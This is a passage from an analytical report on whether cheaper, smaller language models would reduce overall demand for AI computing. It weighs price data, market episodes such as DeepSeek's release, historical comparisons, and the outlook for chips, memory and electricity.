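Later data change both numbers. The thousandfold fall tracks the cheapest model at a given level of ability, which few people may have used. Zhang and colleagues weighted models by use, held ability, speed and other features fixed, and found that prices fell by 71 per cent a year, or about twelvefold in two years. Borri and colleagues had data on the prices customers actually paid, after discounts such as those on stored input. The average price per token fell by about 30 per cent in the 2025 period and by half between January 2024 and April 2026. Buyers therefore took only part of the gain as lower prices. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average price fell by 17 per cent a year, compared with 71 per cent for equal ability. On a logarithmic scale, buyers took about a sixth of the improvement as cheaper tokens and the rest as better models.

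The decline in prices comes almost entirely from new models. Sellers rarely change the price of an existing version. Zhang and colleagues tracked versions from week to week and found that prices, weighted by use, rose by about 11 per cent a year. Two popular models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, had started at promotional prices that their developers later raised.

Elasticity calculated from market growth depends heavily on which of these price measures is used. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. If falling prices had caused all of that growth, elasticity would be about 19 using the average price and 2.9 using the price of equal ability. Neither number is a reliable estimate, because much of the growth had other causes.

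The elasticity estimates also miss the effect of upgrading, because they count tokens. If a firm uses the same number of tokens as last year but spends its savings from lower prices on a model with three times as many active parameters, its use of computing roughly triples. Demand for computing can therefore respond strongly to lower prices even when the elasticity for tokens is low. Demirer and colleagues' case against a short-run Jevons effect covers only tokens.

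How quickly users move to newer models depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a leading model version lost its share of use in each category as newer ones arrived. It lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play. In translation, the average version lost nothing in its first year, partly because developers were still adopting it. Share also declined slowly in trivia and health. An older model remains good enough for these kinds of work, so lower prices are more likely to result in savings. But translation, trivia and health together made up less than 2 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter classified, while programming made up half. OpenRouter's mix is unusual, but these figures suggest that the work where small models would most reliably save computing may be a small part of the total.

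### Cheap models that seemed to add use

Another way to look for extra demand is to track traffic when a new model is released. If a cheap model mostly replaces existing ones, their traffic should fall. If it adds use, total traffic should rise and traffic to the existing models should hold steady.

Demirer and colleagues compared daily traffic in the 20 days before and after several model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February, was fast and cheap but much less capable than the frontier models. Total token use rose along with use of the new model, and use of the leading rivals did not visibly fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and cheap, also seemed to displace little use of other models.

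These cases are some of the most direct evidence that cheap models open up new work, but they are easy to overinterpret. Each comparison includes only the five most popular models at the time, so it could miss traffic that a new model took from dozens of smaller ones. OpenRouter's data cover only its own traffic, so a developer who had been buying from Google directly would look like new demand, as would a large customer that happened to join in the same week. Most launches also left no visible break in the trend of OpenRouter's total traffic, with the exception of Grok Code Fast 1.

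Even if the extra use of Gemini 2.0 Flash was real, it was short-lived, and the model had almost no traffic by December 2025. Its users may have moved to newer cheap models or to more capable ones, and these shifts would have opposite effects on demand for computing.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's worst day

The best-known market reaction to efficient AI came in January 2025. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 20 January it released R1, its low-priced rival to OpenAI's o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, the hyperscalers were buying too many chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded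 by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

Investment then rose. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest US cloud providers planned about $325 billion in capital expenditure for 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. By late 2026 the expected figure had passed $720 billion. Nvidia's market value recovered within months and reached $4 trillion in July 2025.

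The episode disproves the simple prediction that one much cheaper model would quickly stop the growth in spending on AI. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the growth. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, on 21 January, six days before the fall in Nvidia's shares. Reasoning models, which use many tokens, were spreading at the same time. Spending could have risen even faster if DeepSeek had released nothing.

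The market data also suggest that DeepSeek's low prices had a limited effect on the rest of the market. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of other models barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release, even though DeepSeek charged about a tenth as much. In February 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never changed its price, took 83 per cent of paid revenue on OpenRouter. It lost most of that share only when Anthropic released its successor and rivals released several comparable models at the same time. DeepSeek did win users, and its share of OpenRouter tokens peaked at about 20 per cent in mid-2025. But the customers who provided most of the revenue wanted capable models and did not switch to a cheaper one.

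The launch of V3 and R1 is also limited as evidence about small models, because both models are large and still need data-centre chips. It tested how investors and buyers respond to a cheaper large model.

### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

People who expect efficiency to hold down AI's electricity use often cite the decade before the AI boom. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) calculated that computing in the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per unit of computing fell to about a sixth of its earlier level because processors improved, operators put several virtual servers on each machine to keep it busier, and work moved from small company server rooms to large data centres that spend much less of their electricity on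 cooling.

This shows that digital activity can grow without a matching growth in electricity use. It is weaker evidence against a Jevons effect than it appears, because electricity use didn't fall. If greater efficiency had caused all the growth in computing, and electricity had been its only cost, elasticity would have been about 1.03, just enough for a Jevons effect. But much of the growth came from smartphones, video streaming and online business software, which would have spread anyway, and electricity is only part of the cost of computing. The true rebound was probably well below 100 per cent, but the totals alone are not enough to establish that.

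Masanet and colleagues measured computing by counting workloads (roughly, the number of virtual servers in use), so their figures don't show how many chips the industry bought or what it paid for them. Electricity use also did not stay stable. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres' use had risen from about 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, as servers with AI chips spread. Some of the earlier efficiency gains came from closing inefficient server rooms and were hard to repeat once those rooms had closed.

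### From mainframes to personal computers

Supporters of small models sometimes compare them to personal computers, which moved work from shared central machines to cheap ones on people's desks. Total computing grew enormously after that shift. By 2000 manufacturers were shipping more than 130 million personal computers a year, far more than all the mainframes ever built. Most of what people did with personal computers, such as spreadsheets, word processing and games, had never been mainframe work. But IBM, which dominated the mainframe business, lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993.

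The comparison shows that the market for computing can grow while the leading seller of central machines loses money. It provides little evidence about how demand responds to price, because chips improved rapidly throughout the period in both large and small machines, and new software gave people reasons to buy a computer that were unrelated to its price. Nobody knows how much computing the world would have used if the same chips had gone only into mainframes.

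The journal version of Demirer and colleagues' study, in the passage that asator quotes, says personal computers and smartphones fell only modestly in price while becoming many times more capable. Language models, by contrast, have become both much cheaper and much more capable, which leaves buyers more room to save. Personal computers also sat idle for most of the day, whereas many users shared a mainframe and kept it busy, so some of the growth in computing capacity after 1980 went unused. Small models on laptops could repeat that pattern, because many of the chips they run on are already in people's homes and offices. Chips in a company's own underused server would add to chip sales without adding much useful work.

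### The fibre-optic glut

The telecoms crash of 2001 is the most worrying comparison for investors, because efficiency gains helped make new capacity worthless. The Economist estimated in 2003 that the amount of optical fibre in the ground had grown fivefold between 1998 and 2001. Over the same years, better equipment at the ends of each cable raised the capacity of each strand a hundredfold by sending many colours of light down it. Total potential capacity therefore rose 500-fold, while demand rose only fourfold.

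On those figures, the 1998 network could have carried about 25 times the traffic of 2001 with new equipment and no new fibre. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and many operators went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Demand was strong by ordinary standards, but it could not grow fast enough in three years to fill the capacity that more efficient equipment and new construction had together multiplied.

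Bad forecasts contributed to the fibre companies' losses, as did more efficient equipment. WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, found that it was doubling about once a year. A company that planned for WorldCom's rate would have built far too much even if the equipment had never improved, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the loss efficiency caused. The episode also doesn't rule out a large response in demand over a longer period. Cheap capacity later helped make online video practical, but by then many of the companies that had paid for the fibre no longer existed.

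AI infrastructure differs from fibre in how long it lasts and how fully it is used. Fibre stays usable for decades, so the surplus took years to absorb, whereas AI servers last about six years. Most of the new fibre had never carried traffic, while in mid-2026 the hyperscalers were reporting shortages. A glut of AI chips would occur only if demand fell short of the expansion plans that companies are still carrying out. A sudden gain in efficiency could cause that shortfall even while the number of tokens kept rising.

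## How much AI computing would small models leave in place?

A sudden gain in efficiency can reduce only the computing used to answer requests. Developers also use chips to create models, and some customers will keep paying for the most capable model. In the calculation that connects the four quantities, *u* is the share of computing that small models do not affect.

### Training, research and inference

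The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on research, which covers trial runs, failed ideas and models that never reach customers. If small models could affect only inference, *u* for OpenAI was about 0.7.

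Older estimates from companies with large, established services are lower. Google researchers reported that training took about 40 per cent of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Meta researchers reported in a 2022 paper that experiments and training took 30 per cent of the company's AI power capacity. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, and much of the inference at these companies was for ranking advertisements and posts, work that small language models do not replace either.

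Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 gives newer figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, puts computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and notes that they cover more than serving customers. The total doesn't separate inference from training, but the changes between quarters give a rough upper limit on inference. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and computing costs by about $2.2 billion. If Anthropic did not cut research and training in that time, each extra dollar of revenue needed at most 32 cents of inference. If the same rate applied to all revenue, inference took no more than two-thirds of the second quarter's computing costs, so *u* was at least a third. It could be lower if existing customers cost more to serve than new ones.

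The third quarter is harder to interpret because the short-term computing behind its operating loss could have served customers, research or both. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the cost of that computing at $5 billion. If inference cost 32 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have made up 55 per cent of the quarter's computing costs.

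Research and training probably took a larger share of computing in the past. Parekh (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Even if inference had cost as much as Anthropic's entire revenue in early 2025, 60 per cent of the computing bill would have gone on other things.

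OpenAI's newer figures are less detailed. Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. Total spending also includes wages and marketing, so this figure can't replace Epoch's estimate for 2024.

A reasonable range for *u* at the leading developers is therefore one-third to 0.7. It is probably lower for AI computing as a whole, because companies that only host other developers' models do little training. If 40 per cent of inference moved to models that need a tenth of the computing, and use stayed the same, total computing would fall by 24 per cent with *u* at one-third and by 11 per cent with *u* at 0.7.

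More efficient training does not necessarily reduce the computing used for training. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) drew on Epoch's database to estimate the energy used to train 234 notable AI models. Energy use rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025, even though chips became more efficient. They estimate that training GPT-4 alone took 57 million GPU-hours and 33 gigawatt-hours. They suggest that developers used efficiency gains to train larger models, which would be a form of rebound. The trend fits that explanation, but rising investment could also have produced it.

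### The large models behind the small ones

Many small models also need computing from large ones, because they are distilled, which means they are trained on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DeepSeek's R1 is a useful example because the company published most of the figures. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own models. The hours below are for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

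| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training V3, the model on which R1 builds | 2,788,000 |
| Reasoning training for R1 and an experimental predecessor | 142,000 |
| Generating the examples | 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning one student with 8 billion parameters | about 270 |

The last row is an estimate that assumes 5,000 tokens per example, two passes through the data and chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, because the chip also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

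Generating the examples took nearly 20 times as much chip time as training one student, but less than 0.2 per cent of the chip time needed to create the teacher. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student also started from a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had taken about 1.5 million GPU-hours to train. Published footprints can leave out all of this earlier computing. For the 30 fine-tuned or distilled models in their data, Morand and colleagues count only the fine-tuning.

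Whether the teacher's 2.9 million hours should count towards the students' computing depends on why the developer trained the teacher. DeepSeek also sells access to its large models, so it would probably have trained R1 even if it had made no students. If customers stopped paying for large models, a developer would have to justify the whole cost of training a teacher by the value of its students.

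Teacher models can need far more computing when they write text for a small model's main training run. Microsoft's report on its 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 describes about 400 billion tokens of artificial text and training on roughly 10 trillion tokens. If the models that wrote the text had 200 billion active parameters, writing it once would have taken about 19 per cent as much arithmetic as training Phi-4. Rejected drafts and repeated revisions would add to that.

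Large models may also have to check small models' answers after release. Reading an answer takes about as much arithmetic per token as writing it, although a chip can read many tokens at once, which takes less time. If a large model reads the request and answer for one task in twenty, checking adds at most 0.05 of the large model's computing per task. In the main worked example, that would raise the small model's total from 0.34 to 0.39 of the large model's. Checking every answer would eliminate the saving in arithmetic.

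### Why developers train small models for so long

If training were the only cost, a developer would use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers at DeepMind established this rule of thumb in 2022 by training more than 400 models and fitting a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data. Above that ratio, a developer with a fixed training budget would get lower error by making the model larger.

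The best choice changes when the developer also has to pay for inference. A smaller model can reach the same error as a larger one if it trains on more text, and each later request then costs less. The following example compares two models that have the same predicted error and each process 10 trillion tokens for customers. It uses the DeepMind formula with constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024.

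| | 20 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 400 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training, in units of 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Inference, in the same units | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 44.8 | 23.7 |
| Training's share of the total | 11% | 32% |

The smaller model takes 60 per cent more computing to train but nearly halves the total, and training makes up a much larger share of it. After processing 1.2 trillion tokens, the smaller model has saved as much computing as its extra training used. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b processed that many tokens on OpenRouter in about 17 days in mid-2026.

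Real developers use far more training data than the example does. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the amount the 20-to-1 rule suggests. A single firm would rarely have enough traffic to justify this. The online shop, whose requests average 3,300 tokens, would need more than 360 million of them to make up for the computing used in the example's extra training. Long training makes sense for a base model that thousands of firms share and that each can then fine-tune with little computing.

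According to the same formula, no amount of training text would let a model with 8 billion parameters match one with 70 billion trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Better data and distillation, which the formula does not cover, can narrow the gap.

### How expected demand changes the size of a model

Heavy use can also make a larger model worthwhile. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company with no competitors that chooses its model's size, its training data and how many tokens to sell. In the theory, better models sell for higher prices, with diminishing returns. A model's quality is limited by its size or its training data, whichever lags behind, so the company always increases the two together. The theory therefore can't explain why developers train small models for so long, but it shows how demand affects size.

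Let *n* be the number of parameters, *d* the number of training tokens and *t* the number of tokens sold over the model's life. Training takes 6 × *n* × *d* operations and inference takes 2 × *n* × *t*. In the version where price rises with the logarithm of quality, rearranging the condition for maximum profit gives:

*n* = *n*<sub>max</sub> × *t* ÷ (*t* + 6*d*)

*n*<sub>max</sub> is the model size at which one more parameter would add as much to the cost of producing a token as to its price. A company that expects few sales builds a much smaller model, because it has few tokens over which to spread the cost of training. As expected sales grow, the best size approaches *n*<sub>max</sub>.

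Suppose inference takes twice as much computing as training, in line with the upper limit for Anthropic. Then *t* is 6 times *d*, and the best model size is half of *n*<sub>max</sub>. If the number of tokens sold rises tenfold, the best model becomes 1.7 times as large and takes 2.9 times as much computing to train. Popular small models could therefore leave more computing in place, because their developers train them for longer and because growing sales justify larger successors.

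### Work that still goes to the most capable models

Buyers have good reason to pay for a more capable model when failure is expensive. In the earlier example, a frontier model completes a 20-step agent task 90 per cent of the time and a small model completes it 67 per cent of the time. If the frontier run costs $20, the small one costs $3, and a failed run wastes $200 of an engineer's time, the expected cost per run, including failures, is $40 with the frontier model and $69 with the small one. The small model is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than about $74.

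This favours large models for long programming jobs, which also use many tokens. The advantage shrinks if an agent can catch its mistakes with little extra computing or if small models become more reliable.

Scientific research also benefits from more capable models, but individual projects can use little computing. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours and helped to identify a new enzyme system. AT&T, at 45 billion tokens a day, uses that many about every seven minutes. Even at $50 per million tokens, the output price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the search would have cost about $10,500. There would have to be many more such projects before science became a large part of inference.

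AI development is likely to need much more computing, because agents that design experiments also need chips to run those experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. According to his summary, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has little reason to save on inference by using a weaker model for the hardest parts of its research. It can still give routine steps to small models, but it may then use the freed chips for more experiments.

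### If the income moves away

The analysis so far holds *u* fixed as requests move to small models. This assumption may be wrong, because developers expect revenue from inference to repay the cost of training. If a large-model developer's customers move to small models from other suppliers, the developer loses some of the income that would have paid for its next large model and has less reason to train it.

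The formula from Hao and Merrill gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Suppose again that inference takes twice as much computing as training, and that a developer loses 40 per cent of its tokens to small models that need a tenth of the computing. With training unchanged, total computing falls to 0.76 of the original. But the most profitable large model is now 16 per cent smaller and takes 30 per cent less computing to train. If research shrinks in proportion, the total falls to 0.59. The indirect saving is then 0.17, compared with a direct saving of 0.24.

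The effect is stronger if small models also lower the price that customers will pay for a given level of quality, because *n*<sub>max</sub> falls in proportion to that price. It is weaker if customers choose a small model from the same developer, as OpenAI's Luna customers do, because the developer keeps part of the income.

Competition could have the opposite effect. The theory assumes a single seller, but Zhang and colleagues' data show that developers lose customers quickly when a rival releases a better model. A developer that has lost its routine work may therefore do even more training to keep its demanding customers, though this is profitable only if those customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

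Current revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can spend in the next year or two. Anthropic spent far more on computing than it earned in early 2025, and investors covered the difference. By September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Sacra, against $69.8 billion of computing commitments due over the following twelve months. Even with no revenue, those funds would cover about two years of payments at that rate, before wages and other costs. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising income.

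Investors provide this money because they expect large profits later. If they came to believe that small models would take most of the inference market, new funding could stop well before the existing cash ran out. Training budgets could then fall suddenly, even if the first few years of lost sales had barely reduced them.

Spending on training may already be growing at close to the fastest rate that revenue can justify. In the logarithmic version of Hao and Merrill's theory, that limit is 4.1-fold a year. Epoch estimates that training computing grows fivefold a year, and the paper assumes that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, so spending would grow about 3.6-fold, within the limit. Hao and Merrill conclude that growth exceeds the limit, but they compare the limit with growth in computing rather than spending. If chips stopped improving, the limit would fall to threefold,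 and fivefold growth in computing would require fivefold growth in spending.

### Copying by distillation

Distillation can reduce the return on a large model even if customers still want what it can do. A rival can train a cheaper model on answers bought from the large one and compete for the same customers without paying for most of the original research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the output would have cost about $480,000. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3, a model known for being cheap to train, cost more than ten times as much.

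A copy reduces a developer's sales most if it arrives early. If copying halves the number of tokens a developer sells before customers leave, and inference again takes twice as much computing as training, the profit-maximising amount of training falls by 39 per cent. However, new frontier models already take programming customers within weeks, so a copier has little time to reduce sales further. Copying is a greater threat to income from work such as translation, where customers keep using older models for much longer.

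Developers can slow copying by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or limiting access to their strongest models, but a model has to give answers to be useful, and rivals can learn from those answers. Copiers also need someone to keep training better models. If copying made frontier training unprofitable, small models would lose one of their main sources of improvement, and customers with harder work would have more reason to pay for a new large model.

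## What would happen to demand for chips, data centres and electricity?

A frontier model has to run on many linked chips in a data centre, but most small models fit on a single chip. Users can run them in a hyperscaler's data centre, through a smaller hosting company, on their own servers, or on a laptop or phone. The choice affects who buys the chip, how much of its capacity is used, and whether its electricity use counts towards the data-centre total.

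### Four places to run a small model

| Place | Chips and memory | How busy | Who buys the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's data centre | Large GPUs or the company's own AI chips, with high-bandwidth memory | Busiest, because many customers share them | The hyperscaler |
| Smaller host | GPUs, including older and mid-range ones | Busy if the host attracts enough customers | The host |
| Company's own servers | One or a few GPUs, or ordinary server processors | Often idle at night and between requests | The company |
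| Laptop or phone | The device's own processor and ordinary memory | Idle for almost the whole day | An employer or consumer |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, which can read them much faster than it can read ordinary memory. Few operators publish utilisation figures, so the third column ranks utilisation based on how many users share each chip. At one request a second, the H100 that Patil tested cost about 25 times as much per token as at full capacity, and many company servers would have traffic that light.

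Some small models need no GPU. IDC (2026), a market research company, reports that hyperscalers run some inference on clusters of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server, to save money. A server CPU that reads 460 billion bytes per second takes about 17 milliseconds to read an 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. It has to read the whole model for each token, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user, which is still faster than most people read.

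The building also affects electricity use. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA) (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the best hyperscale sites use 1.1 to 1.2 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computing equipment. Older and company-run sites use 1.5 to 1.7, mostly because of cooling. Running the same server therefore takes a third more electricity at a site that uses 1.6 units than at one that uses 1.2. If a company moves work from the more efficient of these two sites to the less efficient one and cuts its servers' electricity use threefold, the total electricity used for that work falls only 2.25-fold.

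### Why chip sales could rise as data centres lose work

Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees who each send 50 short requests a day to an 8-billion-parameter model. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 17 requests a second. Patil's H100 could handle about 23 a second, so one chip in a data centre would be enough. If the firm runs the model on its employees' laptops instead, the work is spread across 10,000 processors, each used for a few minutes a day.

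The data centre now needs one fewer chip, but the effect on total chip sales depends on what the firm would have bought anyway. If its laptops can already run the model, it buys nothing extra and total sales fall slightly. If it pays $200 more per laptop for a better processor and more memory, it spends an extra $2 million, or $500,000 a year over four years, compared with about $61,000 a year to rent the H100. The firm might still prefer laptops because its documents stay on the device and the model works offline.

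Microsoft's standard for AI-capable Windows laptops requires at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a built-in AI processor that can do 40 trillion operations a second. In August 2025 the research company Gartner forecast that AI-capable machines would make up 31 per cent of PC sales that year and 55 per cent in 2026. These sales are weak evidence that work is leaving data centres, because a buyer may never run a language model on the new machine. Manufacturers now put AI processors in most new models, and many buyers had to replace old computers because Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

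Even so, chip makers are preparing for more models to run on local devices. In its results for the quarter to July, NVIDIA (2026) announced RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs that can do a quadrillion operations a second. It also announced software changes that help popular open models run on its PC and desktop hardware. A shift to devices could therefore bring Nvidia new customers, though Apple, Qualcomm, Intel and AMD already supply most of the processors in laptops and phones.

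### Fewer linked racks, more mid-range and older chips

The most expensive AI hardware is designed for models too large for one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation links 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they work as a single computer, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Spencer and Singh estimate that such a rack draws about 130 kilowatts, ten times as much as a 2020 rack, and expect a coming version to draw 600 kilowatts. A small model that fits on one GPU doesn't need this exchange. An operator can run a separate copy on each GPU in the rack, but then most of the money it spent on linking them is wasted.

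This applies less to mixture-of-experts models, which can need little computing but a lot of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up 59 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on an 80-gigabyte H100 but not on most cheaper cards.

The market research company Omdia has found signs that demand is spreading to other kinds of chip. According to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), Omdia estimates that the number of parameters in frontier models has grown by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Meanwhile, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters are replacing ones of around 100 million, and mid-sized open models are gaining users.

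Omdia's figures don't show that AI needs less computing, because developers of closed models rarely publish how large those models are, and parameter counts leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models and agents use. The growth of "small" models can also increase the amount of computing needed. A firm that replaces a 100-million-parameter text classifier with a 7-billion-parameter model does 70 times as much arithmetic per token.

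Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, sees growing interest in mid-range GPUs such as Nvidia's B40, both for mid-sized models and for operators that split each request between two kinds of chip, one to process the input and the other to generate the output. He also finds that older GPUs are keeping their value and staying in service because they run small and mid-sized models cheaply. He considers the previous year's best GPU the main competitor for any new AI chip.

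In an earlier article for Omdia, Harrowell cited Nvidia's A10, a 2020 GPU design that was still in demand for small models. It has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 600 billion bytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model fits in that memory at two bytes per parameter, and the chip reads it in 27 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 on an H100. That gives one user up to 37 tokens a second. When traffic is light, the A10 can run the model at a much lower price.

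Harrowell argued that data centres would need either many single-GPU machines alongside their linked racks or better software for fitting several small models onto one large GPU. If the software improves enough, operators could keep buying large GPUs and fill them with small models, so the mix of chips would change less.

Omdia also expects the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in data centres to move closer to one to one, because agents do part of their work in ordinary software that runs on CPUs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists OpenAI, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave among the firms building systems with Nvidia's Vera CPU. Agents need CPUs whether they call large models or small ones, so rising CPU sales are not evidence that small models are replacing large ones.

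### Custom chips and rental prices

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and some other companies make chips solely for inference. Spencer and Singh report that such chips can do more work per watt than GPUs on some tasks. These chips compete with GPUs for large models as well as small ones. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips to train and run Claude. Nvidia has also begun making an inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX, based on technology from the start-up Groq.

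Custom chips also make chip counts hard to interpret. Groq's first chip kept a model's parameters in very fast on-chip memory, which held only 230 megabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter therefore needed at least 35 Groq chips, although it fits on a single GPU. If a company hosting this model had moved it from GPUs to Groq chips, the number of chips sold would have risen without any increase in the model's use.

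Rental prices should respond to a change in demand sooner than chip sales, because owners can change prices long before they change orders. In June 2025, Amazon's cloud cut its standard price for H100s by up to 44 per cent. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserved time on H200s, a chip from 2024, by about 15 per cent. The increase fits Omdia's finding that older chips are keeping their value, but a general chip shortage would also have raised the price. A rise in the price of older and mid-range chips relative to the newest racks would be stronger evidence that small models are affecting demand.

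### Memory stays scarce

Each small model needs less memory, but small models would not necessarily relieve the memory shortage. Makers of AI chips need more and more high-bandwidth memory. Spencer and Singh write that the leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to build, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027.

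Moving a model to devices multiplies the memory it takes up, because every device needs its own copy. At half a byte per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model in the laptop example takes up 4 gigabytes on each machine, or 40,000 gigabytes across the firm. The H100 it replaces has 80 gigabytes. The H100's high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as laptop memory, so the laptops' copies use roughly 170 times as much capacity as the H100's memory. The extra demand is smaller if the laptops already have memory to spare.

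Long inputs also increase the need for memory. Llama 3 8B's intermediate results for a 100,000-token document take up 13 gigabytes for each request in progress, almost as much as the model itself. Omdia expects operators to move more of these results to ordinary memory and fast storage, which would spread demand to other parts of the memory industry.

### What Nvidia's sales can and cannot show

Nvidia's sales are still growing, whereas they should be weakening if small models were already reducing demand for AI chips by a large amount. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110 per cent in a year. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the split by type of customer. The table adds the previous two quarters, from S&P Global (2026) and Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). All revenue is in billions of dollars.

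| Segment | Quarter to April | Quarter to July | Quarter to October | Growth in the year to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale data centres | 38 | 48.7 | 60.1 | about 71% |
| Other data centres | 37 | 40.3 | 47.5 | 195% |
| Edge computing | about 6.4 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 42% |

Nvidia's revenue from edge computing, its name for computing outside data centres, grew much more slowly than its data-centre revenue. Edge computing's share of total revenue fell from about 10 per cent to 7 per cent over the year. Data-centre revenue rose by $56.4 billion and edge revenue by $2.4 billion. Even if all the extra edge sales had been for running small models locally, they would have equalled only about 4 per cent of the growth in data-centre sales.

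The edge figures are a poor measure of local AI. They include gaming PCs, consoles, workstations, mobile-network equipment, robots and cars, but exclude Apple's laptops and almost all phones. They are also in dollars, so higher prices could account for part of the growth.

Nvidia's sales to data centres other than those of hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year. This segment includes the smaller hosts and company servers that suit small models, but also national computing projects and specialist AI clouds, which rent many of their chips to frontier developers. Its growth therefore does not necessarily show a move towards smaller sites. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business. Their share fell from about 49 per cent in the quarter to April to 44 per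 cent in the quarter to October, because hyperscale sales grew faster.

Companies may still buy more of their own hardware. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that annual revenue from AI infrastructure will grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, with businesses that use AI accounting for a growing share. These businesses could use the hardware to run models of any size.

*Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that Nvidia doesn't report training and inference separately. The company's segments also don't show the size of the models that customers run, so its sales can't be used to measure the effect of small models. But because sales rose, any reduction in demand from small models must have been smaller than the increase from other causes that year.

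A smaller effect is hard to test for. In August 2025, Omdia forecast that the market for AI data-centre chips would grow by about 67 per cent that year, much more slowly than before, partly because of the shift to smaller, specialised models. Nvidia's data-centre revenue then more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Small models may still have slowed demand, since Nvidia's revenue might have grown even faster without them.

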